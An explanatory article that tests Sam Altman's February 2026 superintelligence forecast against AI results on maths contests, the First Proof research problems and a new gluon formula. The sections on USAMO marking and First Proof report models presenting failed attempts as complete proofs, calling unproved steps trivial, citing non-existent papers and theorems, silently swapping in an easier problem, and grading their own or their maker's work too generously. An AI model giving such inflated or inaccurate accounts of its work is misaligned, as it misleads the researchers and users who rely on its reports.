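# The AI results in mathematics and physics behind Sam Altman's February 2026 superintelligence forecast

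## What Altman said in New Delhi and which results he meant

Sam Altman, chief executive of ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, told an audience in New Delhi on 19 February 2026 that AI had gone in little over a year from struggling with school mathematics to doing research-level mathematics and producing new results in theoretical physics. He then forecast that early superintelligence, by which he meant AI that outperforms the best scientists and executives at their jobs, might be only a couple of years away.

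Altman was talking about language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Companies then train them further to answer questions and solve problems. Developers like to test them on mathematics, partly because its problems come in recognised grades of difficulty and partly because an expert can usually show when an answer is wrong. Research results also bear directly on the forecast, because half of Altman's description of superintelligence was that it would do better research than the best scientists can.

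Altman spoke for about eight minutes at the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series of global AI summits. The summit brought officials, business leaders and researchers to New Delhi from 16 to 20 February, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026).

### The claim and the forecast

Altman made the claim about mathematics and physics in one sentence, twelve seconds into the speech according to a time-stamped transcript on Dailymotion. He contrasted systems that "struggled with high school-level math" with systems that can do research-level mathematics "and derive novel results in theoretical physics". He named no model, problem or paper. The session record in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026) has the claim in the same words, although the preceding sentence is garbled.

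Less than a minute later, Altman said OpenAI believed that, "on our current trajectory", "early versions of true superintelligence" might be only a couple of years away. If that was right, he said, data centres could hold more than half of the world's intellectual capacity by the end of 2028. He called this "an extraordinary statement to make" and added that "of course we could be wrong", but asked his listeners to consider it seriously. Angelo (2026) reported both forecasts the same day in *Sam Altman says not even the CEO’s job is safe from AI*.

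These predictions differ because superintelligence depends on how good the best system is, while the share of intellectual capacity in data centres depends at least partly on how many machines there are. That share could in principle pass one half because companies had built a great many machines running merely competent models. Altman gave no measure for intellectual capacity, so it is hard to say how to judge whether this prediction has come true at the end of 2028. The superintelligence prediction is easier to check against evidence, because he described what he meant. He said a superintelligence, "at some point on its development curve", would do a better job of running a major company than any executive ("certainly me"), or do better research than the best scientists.

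Altman joined the two parts of that description with "or" and applied them to a later point in the system's development, so an "early version" might arrive before it meets either. He had set a different standard five months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that in September 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that "in another couple of years" AI might plausibly make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own", and that this would start to feel like something properly called superintelligence. Making one such discovery is a much lower standard than doing better research across the board. He gave a couple of years on both occasions, which taken literally moves the date from late 2027 to early 2028, though the phrase is too loose to give the shift much weight.

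The word "trajectory" connects the scientific results to the forecast. Altman described how far AI had progressed and how long that took, and assumed the progress would continue. He did not argue from any particular theorem to superintelligence. Later in the speech he stated the condition explicitly, saying "if we are right, and systems continue to improve at this pace". His argument therefore depends on the starting point as much as on the end point.

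Altman dated the start to his previous visit to India, "a little over a year ago". Reuters' *OpenAI’s Altman meets with India IT minister to discuss country’s AI plans* reports that he met the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, on a Wednesday, during his first visit since 2023. An Indian government page on the visit, IndBiz's *OpenAI sees India as a key AI market with rapid user growth* (2025), is dated Thursday, 6 February 2025, so the meeting was on 5 February, a year and two weeks before the keynote.

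### The other tellings that week

Altman told the same story at least twice more in New Delhi, and the starting point shifted.

One version comes from the news agency IANS. *India to become OpenAI’s biggest market soon* quotes him on the day of the keynote, at an event it does not identify, as saying that AI could "barely solve" high-school problems two years earlier, "became good at them" about a year earlier, and reached research-level mathematics "as recently as last week". The broadcaster NDTV ran the same text as *'India To Be OpenAI's Biggest Market Soon'*, under a headline that places the remarks at the summit. None of these sentences is in the keynote, so he probably said them at another appearance that day. The quotation also credits AI with "discovering new problems that humans have not yet identified", which matches none of the results OpenAI listed that week. "Problems" may be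 a slip, by Altman or the agency, for "results".

Altman gave the fullest version on 20 February, when Anant Goenka interviewed him for Express Adda, an interview series run by The Indian Express. According to VibeCodeHQ's *Sam Altman*, a blog write-up of the video, Altman said that a year earlier AI could do "okay" at high-school mathematics, that by the previous summer it was competing at the hardest international competitions, and that the week before, a model had solved seven of ten research problems set by professional mathematicians. Stellar Moments' *Sam Altman Unfiltered* (2026), another blog's account of the interview, gives the same sequence and the same number. Both paraphrase his remark about the seven problems, so the number is reliable but his exact wording is less certain.

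Within two days, Altman described AI's ability in school mathematics in early 2025 in three ways: it "struggled", it was "okay", and it had become "good". If AI was already good at school mathematics in February 2025, then some of the progress he described in the keynote happened before the period he gave for it, and the full advance took about two years rather than one. His accounts differ mainly in where AI started and barely in where it ended up. Examination results from that period can settle which description of the starting point fits best.

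Altman gave Goenka a second reason for his forecast, which was that the technology OpenAI was using internally was speeding up its own development. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* quotes him as calling artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) "pretty close" and superintelligence "not that far off", with "a faster takeoff than I originally thought".

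### What counts as research-level

All three versions go from school problems to research, and the one at Express Adda puts competitions in between. Slides from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, divide the range more finely. They rank undergraduate and graduate problems above olympiad problems, followed by simple research problems that mathematicians solve in their daily work, problems whose solutions become the main results of papers in leading journals, and long-standing open problems. The last three levels are all research, so a system that has reached the first of them "can do research-level mathematics" in an ordinary sense but may still be far from solving long-standing open problems.

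A research-level problem is one that arose in a mathematician's or physicist's own research, rather than one written for an examination. It need not be open. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten such questions from their own work, which they had already answered, and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Such questions are hard for an AI system because there is no published solution for it to have learned from. Competition problems also have relatively short solutions, according to a speaker in a conversation transcribed on FindTube, because contestants have to find them within a few hours.

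How an examiner marks a problem matters as much as its level. Asking how many ways there are to colour a certain figure is a final-answer problem. A computer can mark it by comparing one number with the right one, so a model that reaches the right number by guessing or bad reasoning gets full credit. Showing that the number of colourings is always even is a proof problem, and somebody has to read the whole argument because a single false step can invalidate it.

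Some research-level problems have a unique answer, while others require a proof. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) lists a research-level test called Benchmarks in Leipzig, which has 100 unique-answer questions from 49 mathematicians. The ten questions from Abouzaid and colleagues require proofs.

Checking a proof by reading it is slow, and few people can do it. If the theorem and proof are written in Lean, a computer language made for this purpose, a machine can check every step. A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the intended theorem, but that takes far less work than refereeing the proof. By the summer of 2026 OpenAI was publishing Lean versions along with its proofs, as Willison (2026) noted of a set of ten that August. In February it had relied on experts to read its proofs, and its own assessment of those proofs changed within days.

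An ordinary language model starts answering immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out a long chain of steps, in which it can try a method, detect that it fails and try another. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, so such models already existed on the date Altman measured from.

A scaffold, or harness, is a program built around a model. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), which covers the later and more formal round of the same test, defines a harness as code that calls publicly available models. Academic teams from ETH Zurich and Aarhus, from UCLA, and from Princeton each entered one. A typical scaffold asks the model for a draft, has another copy check it for mistakes, sends the criticism back and repeats. This can produce considerably better results than asking the model once.

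"The AI solved it" can therefore describe quite different arrangements. In OpenAI's own February attempt at the ten questions, people did some of a scaffold's work. They sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy, they passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT for checking, and for some problems they picked the best of a few attempts.

### The results behind the claim

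Altman was almost certainly referring to First Proof, the project by Abouzaid and ten co-authors. At Express Adda he described a model's work the week before on ten research problems from professional mathematicians. OpenAI had released its attempts at the ten First Proof questions on Saturday 14 February, six days before the interview, and no other event that week fits his description. Stellar Moments calls the test "FrontierProof", which is very likely a mishearing.

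The mathematicians had already solved the problems but had not published the solutions, so both blogs are wrong in an important respect to call them unsolved. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple had been open for years before that, and the company thought a university department with the right specialists could conceivably solve many of the ten in a week. That would put them somewhere around the first two research rungs of the ladder. First Proof therefore supports the claim "can do research-level mathematics" but does not by itself support any claim about new knowledge, and Altman conflated the two at Express Adda.

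The count of seven is also unofficial. The organisers set no rules for this first round and graded nothing, and on the day of the interview OpenAI said that "at least five" had a high chance of being correct.

Altman didn't specify which physics result he meant, but the evidence strongly suggests it was a formula for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. OpenAI had announced it on 13 February, six days before the keynote, and the announcement's title, *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026), closely matches his phrase on stage. The formula gives a scattering amplitude, the quantity from which physicists compute the probability that particles interact in a given way, for a case where many physicists had expected it to be zero. According to Harvard Gazette (2026), GPT-5.2 Pro proposed the answer and a second OpenAI system proved it after running for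 12 hours. The physicists then spent a week analysing the solution, checking the calculations by hand and writing the paper.

The word "novel" is accurate here. Even Anthropic, a rival laboratory, called this "a genuinely new result" in *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), while asking how far the method would generalise. But Altman spoke of "results", and this is only one. He may have used the plural loosely, or he may have had earlier, smaller pieces of work in mind.

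OpenAI named some candidates on 20 February, when its post on First Proof listed the earlier work that the attempt built on: a gold-medal-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a set of case studies from November 2025 in which the model GPT-5 helped researchers in mathematics, physics, biology and other fields, and the gluon formula. The Olympiad is plainly the "hardest international competitions" of the interview. It is an intermediate step in Altman's account, since Olympiad problems are not research. The case studies are the least certain match of the four. Altman did not mention them in any of the three tellings, and the only links to what he said are OpenAI's list and the fact that some of the studies are in physics.

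Altman probably did not mean the October 2025 episode involving problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI staff had drawn attention to ten problems that a public catalogue marked as open and for which the company's models had found solutions, mostly by searching the existing literature. In a catalogue, "open" may mean only that the catalogue's keeper had not seen the answer. The Decoder calls the post about the solutions by Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, misleading, and reports that it led to a public quarrel with Demis Hassabis of Google. OpenAI left the episode out of its February list.

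Both main results involved internal OpenAI systems, which affects how to read "systems that can do". The model that attempted First Proof was internal and still in training at the time, and an internal system proved the gluon formula. Of the models involved, only GPT-5.2, which proposed the formula, was available to people in the audience. Altman was describing OpenAI's most advanced internal systems, which were more capable than those available to the 100 million weekly users in India he mentioned.

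The table sets these events in order, with what each contributes to his account.

| Date | Event | Place in Altman's account | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February 2025 | Altman meets India's IT minister | The visit "a little over a year ago", his starting point | Reuters, IndBiz |
| July 2025 | An OpenAI reasoning model scores at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad | The competitions of "last summer" at Express Adda | OpenAI |
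| September 2025 | Altman speaks to Die Welt about discoveries beyond human reach | Earlier and lower bar for superintelligence | Fortune |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff publicise ten Erdős solutions, most of them found in the literature | None | The Decoder |
| November 2025 | OpenAI publishes case studies of GPT-5 in science | Possible part of "novel results"; weak evidence | OpenAI |
| Early February 2026 | Eleven mathematicians publish the ten First Proof questions | The ten research problems | Abouzaid and colleagues |
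| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI announces the gluon formula | "Novel results in theoretical physics"; strong evidence | OpenAI |
| 13 February 2026 | The First Proof authors post their own solutions | None | Abouzaid and colleagues |
| 14 February 2026 | OpenAI releases its attempts at all ten questions | "Research-level mathematics"; matches his own description | OpenAI |
| 19 February 2026 | Keynote at the AI Impact Summit | School mathematics a struggle a little over a year earlier | Dailymotion |
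| 19 February 2026 | Remarks at an unidentified event in New Delhi | Barely able two years earlier, good one year earlier | IANS |
| 20 February 2026 | Express Adda interview | "Okay" one year earlier; seven of ten research problems solved | VibeCodeHQ |
| 20 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes its assessment of its First Proof attempts | "At least five" likely correct | OpenAI |

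## Mathematics examinations: what AI could do before the speech

Contest scores from late 2024 and early 2025 show which of Altman's accounts of his starting point is closest to the truth. The result depends heavily on the model tested and on whether the examiner marks only the final answer or the whole argument.

### Marking the answer

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, or AIME, is a contest for strong US high-school students, who qualify through an earlier round. It has fifteen questions, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. AI companies began testing their models on it because older tests had become too easy. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), leading models did so well on two of those tests, MATH and GSM8K, that the scores no longer distinguished them.

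On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, averaged 1.8 questions out of 15, or 12%, though the appendix to the same page gives 9.3% for a single attempt. The reasoning model o1 averaged 11.1, or 74%. When o1 answered each question 64 times and OpenAI took the most common answer, its score rose to 83%. When a separately trained scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts, the score reached 93%, enough to rank among the top 500 students in the country. Taking the most common answer helped GPT-4o much less, raising its score from 9.3% to 13.4%, so its errors were not occasional slips that repeated attempts could correct.

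OpenAI (2025) released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January 2025, five days before the New Delhi meeting from which Altman later measured progress. At its highest effort setting, it scored 83.6%. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) gave this score as 87.3%, a difference of about half a question per paper. GPT-4.5, the company's largest chat model at the time, answered without reasoning first and scored 36.7%.

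| Model | Reasons before answering? | AIME 2024, single attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 9.3% (12% elsewhere on the same page) |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36.7% |
| o1-preview | Yes | 44.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 74.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 83.6% or 87.3% |

"Struggled" is a fairly good description of ChatGPT's default free model in February 2025, but a poor one of the reasoning model that free users could also select. Someone who typed an AIME question into the free version got GPT-4o, which would probably fail. Selecting "Reason" first gave them o3-mini at medium effort, which OpenAI rated level with o1, and they could then expect about eleven right answers out of fifteen.

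The reasoning model is the better comparison for Altman's purposes. The results he cited in 2026 came largely from OpenAI's most advanced internal systems, so the equivalent starting point would be the most advanced system of early 2025. OpenAI had already announced such a system in December 2024, the then unreleased o3, and reported that it scored 96.7% on the AIME.

The AIME is far harder than ordinary schoolwork. On MATH, a collection of mostly easier contest questions, GPT-4o already scored 60.3% and o1 scored 94.8%. Any argument that AI "struggled" has to rest on a different kind of question.

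### What a proof problem demands

The best AIME performers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems over two days and awards marks for the full argument. In the first problem of 2025, k and d are positive whole numbers, and contestants had to prove that, for every sufficiently large odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d.

In base 2n the places are worth 1, 2n, (2n)² and so on, just as in ordinary notation they are worth 1, 10 and 100. Take n = 101 and k = 3. Then nᵏ is 1,030,301, the base is 202, and

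1,030,301 = 25 × 202² + 50 × 202 + 101,

so the digits are 25, 50 and 101. An AIME-style version might ask for the smallest digit of 101³ in base 202. The answer is 25, and a calculator will find it.

The Olympiad version covers every k, every d and infinitely many values of n. A contestant could try a hundred values, see the digits grow and correctly conclude that the statement is true, but still score no points without a proof. A proof follows.

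1. Number the places from the right, starting at 0. To find the digit in place i, divide nᵏ by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ and keep the remainder, r. Then divide r by (2n)ⁱ and round down.
2. Since nᵏ is smaller than (2n)ᵏ, it has at most k digits, so i is never more than k − 1. Therefore nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ are both multiples of nⁱ⁺¹, and so is r.
3. The remainder is not zero, because nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even, and an even number cannot divide an odd one. So r is at least nⁱ⁺¹.
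4. Dividing by (2n)ⁱ shows that the digit is at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down. The smallest this bound can be is n/2ᵏ⁻¹, rounded down, which is greater than d whenever n is greater than 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).

The third step of the proof requires n to be odd. The statement is false for even numbers. For example, with n = 100 and k = 2, the number is 10,000, which has digits 50 and 0 in base 200. An argument that never uses the oddness of n must therefore contain a mistake.

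Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) drew up a seven-point marking scheme for this problem in *Proof or Bluff?*. It awards one point for a formula that gives each digit, three for rewriting that formula in terms of a remainder, two for the lower bound, and one for choosing how large n must be. A contestant who doesn't show that nᵏ has at most k digits loses the last point. On this problem, o3-mini averaged half a point.

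### Marking the whole argument

That half point comes from a test that Petrov and colleagues began in March 2025, within hours of the release of that year's USAMO problems, so the models could not have trained on published solutions. The researchers told each model that human judges would mark its work and that it should include every step, not just state the result. Each model attempted each problem four times.

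The four markers had either represented their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of team selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven points. The USAMO publishes no official marking scheme, so the team checked solutions from a contest forum and used them to write its own. The markers did not know which model had written each solution, although the work of five models that the team added later was not fully anonymous.

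| Model | Problem 1 (of 7) | Problem 4 (of 7) | Total (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | 7.0 | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5 | 3.5 | 10.3 |
| o3 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| o4-mini | 6.3 | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, original | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Grok 3 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Flash-Thinking | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.7 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| QwQ | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| o1-pro | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
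| o3-mini | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

None of the six models in the first round of marking reached 5% of the available points. The bottom seven models in the table produced 168 solutions, of which only one, by Grok 3 on the first problem, earned full marks. Running o1-pro cost about two hundred times as much as running o3-mini, but it did not do meaningfully better. With six problems and four attempts at each, Petrov and colleagues could separate the top four models from the rest but could not reliably rank the models within either group.

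The most common errors were failures of logic, such as unjustified steps or claims about one case extended to all cases. Models often generalized from patterns in small examples without proof. They also called crucial steps "trivial" without proving them, which the markers noted especially in o3-mini. When Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck, it tended to cite theorems that the markers could not find. The models' calculations were mostly correct. All nine correct solutions to the geometry problem relied on long algebra instead of the geometric insight that would have shortened them.

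For research use, the models' false confidence was perhaps a bigger problem than their low scores. Human contestants usually know when they have failed to solve a problem, but the models almost always presented their attempts as complete solutions. The main exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous argument. The models also could not mark proofs reliably. Given the marking scheme and a correct solution, o3-mini awarded its own work 19.5 points out of 42, while the human markers had given it 0.9. A later model, o4-mini, was much closer to the human marks overall but favoured solutions from OpenAI's models.

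Models that did well on the AIME did poorly here partly because USAMO problems are harder, so the drop from over 80% to about 2% is not due only to having to write proofs. Petrov and colleagues also point to training. Developers had improved reasoning models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that ended in the right answer, which rewards a lucky guess as much as a valid proof. This could leave a model with a strong habit of giving a single final answer. When asked to find all numbers with a certain property, one model, QwQ, correctly worked out that every even number qualified, but then put only the number 2 in a box as its final answer.

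Voting has the same limitation. It works by counting which of, say, sixty-four numerical answers is most common, so it can't choose among sixty-four different proofs. Those have to be read and judged competently, which the models did poorly in early 2025.

### How fair the baseline was

Altman's keynote claim that AI had "struggled" is therefore misleading as a description of the best models' answers. Of his three versions, the one in which AI had become "good" by then fits the AIME record best, because scores had jumped from about 10% to 74% by September 2024, well before his visit to India.

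His claim is more accurate for proofs, where most of the advance he described did take place within the year. At least four of the models in the USAMO test, including o1-pro and o3-mini, existed in some form when he visited, and none of them averaged more than 2 points out of 42. "High-school math" is a loose description of olympiad proofs, although high-school students do sit the contest. Proofs are also a more relevant starting point for a claim about research, since most mathematical research consists of proving things.

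### The International Mathematical Olympiad of July 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the world's leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Each problem is worth seven points, as at the USAMO.

Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 that year. Both companies used unreleased reasoning models that wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Both systems solved the first five problems and failed on the sixth, which asked for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can be placed on a 2025 by 2025 grid so that exactly one square in every row and every column stays uncovered. The answer is 2,112, and a full solution must both give an arrangement with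 that many tiles and prove that no arrangement uses fewer.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both scored 35 points, but different people marked their solutions. The IMO coordinators who mark the students' papers also marked Google DeepMind's solutions. OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof independently and then had to agree on the score. The marking mattered because 35 was exactly the threshold for gold, so losing one point would have meant silver. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind argued that nobody could claim a medal without being marked against the organisers' official guidelines, which are not public. OpenAI had published its proofs, so outsiders could at least judge them for themselves. It is fair to call OpenAI's result "gold-medal-level", although only Google DeepMind had an official score.

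The companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. OpenAI announced on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google DeepMind waited until 21 July. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said his company had respected the IMO board's request to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had been recognised. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that an organiser had asked his company only to wait until after the ceremony, and that it had.

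The best score rose from 30% on the USAMO to 83% on a comparable contest within a few months, partly because Petrov and colleagues tested public models while the laboratories entered private ones. Scaffolds also made a large difference. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that same July that Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored about a quarter of the marks on the USAMO, could solve five of the six IMO problems inside a scaffold. The public model could evidently do more than a single attempt showed, although Huang and Yang's result was not officially marked.

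### The Putnam and the Olympiad of July 2026

The next major test before Altman's speech was the December 2025 Putnam competition, in which undergraduates in the United States and Canada have six hours to solve twelve proof problems. ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 solved eleven of the twelve within nine hours. A system from Axiom Math solved all twelve, some of them after the six-hour limit. Both systems wrote their proofs in Lean, which ruled out disputes about lenient marking. The extra time makes the comparison with students less exact.

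In July 2026, five months after the speech, an AI model earned full marks at the IMO in Shanghai. The model, dots-note-3.0 from the Chinese social-media company RedNote, scored 42 out of 42. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Techxplore report, participating companies received the problems only after the students had sat the papers, and had to submit solutions by a deadline. RedNote said that the rules forbade human intervention and that the organisers marked the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores.

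Huawei also scored 42, and both companies claim to have been first. Zhong (钟, 2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌*, reports that Huawei entered a system designed specifically for the competition, which could use outside tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. RedNote's entry was the lightest of three related models, according to Chen, and the company planned to release it openly. A year earlier, two of the world's richest laboratories had needed unreleased systems to score 35.

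Other models may have done just as well. InternetUA also notes that Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and the Chinese company Moonshot, and reported 42 points for each. His test was informal and the IMO did not mark it, so it is weaker evidence than the two official entries. If his results are even roughly right, IMO scores no longer distinguish the leading systems.

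### What a contest score can measure

Contests like the IMO are useful for judging Altman's claim because the format and marking scale stay the same while the problems are new each year. Hundreds of talented people attempt the same problems under known conditions, so AI systems can be compared with them over time. The best systems went from well below the medal-winners in March 2025 to level with the top seven contestants in July 2026, though the March 2025 result comes from public models on the USAMO.

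The scale stops at 42 points, though, so a model that barely solves the sixth problem gets the same mark as one that could solve much harder problems.

A contest also removes much of what makes research difficult. Contestants know before starting that each problem can be solved in an hour or two with school mathematics or, at the Putnam, undergraduate mathematics. They also know that any statement they are asked to prove is true. Mathematicians doing research often have none of these assurances. The conjecture may be false, the necessary theory may not exist yet, and months of effort may show only that the question was a poor one. A perfect score at the IMO is good evidence that a system can write a rigorous proof of a few pages, but it doesn't show how well the system would do on a question from a mathematician's own research.

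## First Proof: a test on unpublished research problems

The ten First Proof questions came from mathematicians' own research, so nobody had designed them to be solved quickly. The eleven organisers posted them on 5 February 2026 and invited anyone to try. They kept their own proofs, each roughly five pages or less, encrypted until just before midnight Pacific time on 13 February.

Most of the questions were lemmas, the smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues chose lemmas because they thought the main theorems were beyond current AI systems. They acknowledged that many of the ten questions were not important enough to publish alone, and estimated that a typical mathematician might produce and answer only a few such questions a year.

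### The ten problems and the verdicts

On 4 and 5 February the organisers tried the questions on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. They used two prompts, one with an instruction not to search the web. The table gives the organisers' verdict on the best public attempt at each problem, OpenAI's assessment of its own attempts as of 20 February, and the verdict of the experts Google DeepMind consulted about its entry, Aletheia.

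| Problem | Field | Public models | OpenAI's unreleased model | Aletheia, better of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stochastic analysis | Wrong | Not on its list of likely successes | No answer |
| 2 | Representation theory | Wrong | Withdrawn | Correct |
| 3 | Algebraic combinatorics | Trivial answer the question had ruled out | Not on its list | No answer |
| 4 | Polynomials with real roots | Wrong | Likely correct | No answer |
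| 5 | Algebraic topology | Right statement, incomplete proof | Likely correct | Correct |
| 6 | Spectral graph theory | No valid proof | Likely correct | No answer |
| 7 | Lattices in Lie groups | Wrong | Not on its list | Correct |
| 8 | Symplectic geometry | Repairable gap | Not on its list | Correct according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 9 | Tensor analysis | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |
| 10 | Numerical linear algebra | Correct | Likely correct | Correct |

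The public models solved problems 9 and 10, and closely related results had already been published for both. Problem 9 extends a theorem that its contributor, Joe Kileel, had published with two co-authors in 2024, from tables of numbers with three dimensions to tables with four. Kileel thought that a model that found and understood the earlier paper would have a head start. However, the successful attempt used a different argument from Kileel's own proof, and some other attempts ended with the wrong conclusion that the relations he had asked for did not exist.

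Several of the failed attempts left out the hard part of the problem. For problem 1, GPT-5.2 Pro's answer cited a note on the contributor's home page for a detailed proof, but the note contained only a very short sketch. Problem 3 asked for a random process that settles into a given distribution, without using the formula for that distribution to define the process. The best attempts used a standard method that requires that formula and works for any distribution. One attempt at problem 5 attributed the result to a paper that does not exist.

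### A problem that the models solved

Problem 10, from Tamara Kolda, concerns tables with several dimensions and many blanks. Suppose a table records how 1,000 people rated 1,000 films at 1,000 points in time. It has a billion cells, but perhaps only a million contain a rating. A common way to fill the gaps is to describe the ratings as a sum of, say, ten patterns. Each pattern has one number for each person, one for each film and one for each time, and it contributes to a cell the product of the numbers for that cell's person, film and time.

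A program finds the patterns by fixing the numbers for people and films and solving for the times, then solving for the people and the films in turn in the same way. Kolda asked about one such step, in which the unknown numbers must also vary smoothly. With n times and r patterns, the step has nr unknowns, in this case 10,000. A standard solver needs about (nr)³ operations, or a trillion. Kolda wanted a faster method that avoided work proportional to the size of the full table.

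The question named the method to use, conjugate gradients, which improves a guess in rounds. It never needs the whole system of equations written out, only a way to multiply the system's matrix by the current guess. The solver can do that multiplication without touching the blank cells:

1. Multiply the current guess, an n by r table, by the n by n matrix K that enforces smoothness. This takes about n²r operations.
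2. For each of the q cells that contain a rating, combine the r numbers for its time with the r numbers for its person and film. This takes about qr operations.
3. Add up the results for each time and pattern, weighting them by the same person-and-film numbers. This takes another qr.
4. Multiply by K again, for another n²r, and add a multiple of the first step's result, which the equations include to prevent overfitting.

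In the example, n²r and qr are both 10 million, so a round takes about 40 million operations. Computing every cell would take at least 10 billion. A full answer also needs a preconditioner, an easily computed approximation to the system that reduces the number of rounds.

Kolda judged the best AI solution correct, and better than the human one because it needed fewer operations. It used an insight that Kolda had not seen but called obvious in hindsight. Kolda then searched for the technique and found the main idea in an earlier paper, which the model had not cited. So the model had given an expert something useful, but the earlier paper makes the result weaker evidence that the model could invent a method.

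### Where an attempt at problem 2 broke

Problem 2, from Paul Nelson, is in representation theory, which studies symmetries by turning them into matrices. Nelson asked whether a single function W works for every representation of a certain kind, meaning that each representation has a partner function V for which a certain integral combining W and V is finite and never zero.

Some attempts chose a different W for each representation, although the problem asked for a single W that works for all of them. Nelson noted that this easier version already has a well-known solution, and that the change was not always disclosed in the models' answers.

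GPT-5.2 Pro's best attempt did not make that mistake. It found a suitable W and, like Nelson's own proof, reduced the question to finding a V for which

∫ V(g) ψ(−Qgₙₙ) dg

is not zero. Here g runs over a group of n by n matrices, gₙₙ is the matrix's bottom-right entry, Q is a fixed number, and ψ turns its input into a complex number of size 1. Each value of the integrand is a complex number, which one can picture as an arrow, and the integral adds the arrows up. The danger is that they cancel.

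The model tried to choose V so that all the arrows were the same and could not cancel. But this is impossible in general even when n is 1, where the integral is a Gauss sum, a classical object in number theory. Apart from a constant factor, one of the simplest Gauss sums has four arrows of length 1, pointing at 36°, 72°, 288° and 324°. Their vertical parts cancel and their horizontal parts add up to √5, or about 2.24. No two of these arrows point the same way, so a proof has to show that different arrows do not add up to zero.

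To justify its choice, the model cited a "standard" result that V could vanish outside a small region. Nelson pointed out that no such V exists. If V is non-zero at one matrix, it is also non-zero at every non-zero multiple of that matrix, so it cannot vanish everywhere outside the region. Most of the attempt was sound, and a reader from another field would probably have accepted the false step because it looked like a routine citation.

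### OpenAI's changing count

OpenAI published its attempts at midnight on 14 February, a minute after the deadline. James Lee, a researcher there, said the unreleased model solved problems 9 and 10 first, and at least three more as its training continued. Problems 9 and 10 are the two that public models had also solved, so problems 4, 5 and 6 are better evidence of what the new model added.

Problem 6 shows the difference. It concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. If each point has a number, the tension in a line is the square of the difference between the numbers at its ends. For ε between 0 and 1, a set of points is "ε-light" if the lines joining points in the set carry at most a fraction ε of the total tension, whatever the numbers are. Daniel Spielman asked whether there is a positive constant c such that, for every ε, every graph has an ε-light set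 containing at least a fraction cε of its points.

A graph made of separate pairs shows that c cannot exceed one half. All the tension could be in one pair, so for ε below 1 a light set can include at most one member of each pair. GPT-5.2 Pro gave this upper limit but wrote that it could not answer the actual question. OpenAI's unreleased model produced a proof, which the company thought was probably correct after hearing from experts.

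OpenAI first listed six problems it had likely solved, numbers 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. By 20 February it had dropped problem 2 because of the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, and it claimed "at least five". Altman said seven that day. For seven to be right, at least two of the attempts at problems 1, 3, 7 and 8 would have had to succeed. OpenAI said only that several attempts were still under review.

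No panel settled the number, and *First Proof Second Batch* describes the first round's verdicts as informal community consensus. The best-supported figure is five, which OpenAI itself gave as a minimum after consulting experts.

The count moved partly because flawed proofs at this level are hard to spot. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 First Proof solutions that experts had already judged, ten of them invalid. A model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics in well-organised arguments. When Sun made the model expand each step and justify every outside theorem, it caught all ten but also failed to verify three of the eleven valid proofs. On problem 7, the obstacle was an assumption that specialists leave unstated.

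### How much the staff helped

OpenAI described its supervision as limited, but its staff suggested retries, passed material to ChatGPT and chose among attempts. After hearing from experts, they also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs.

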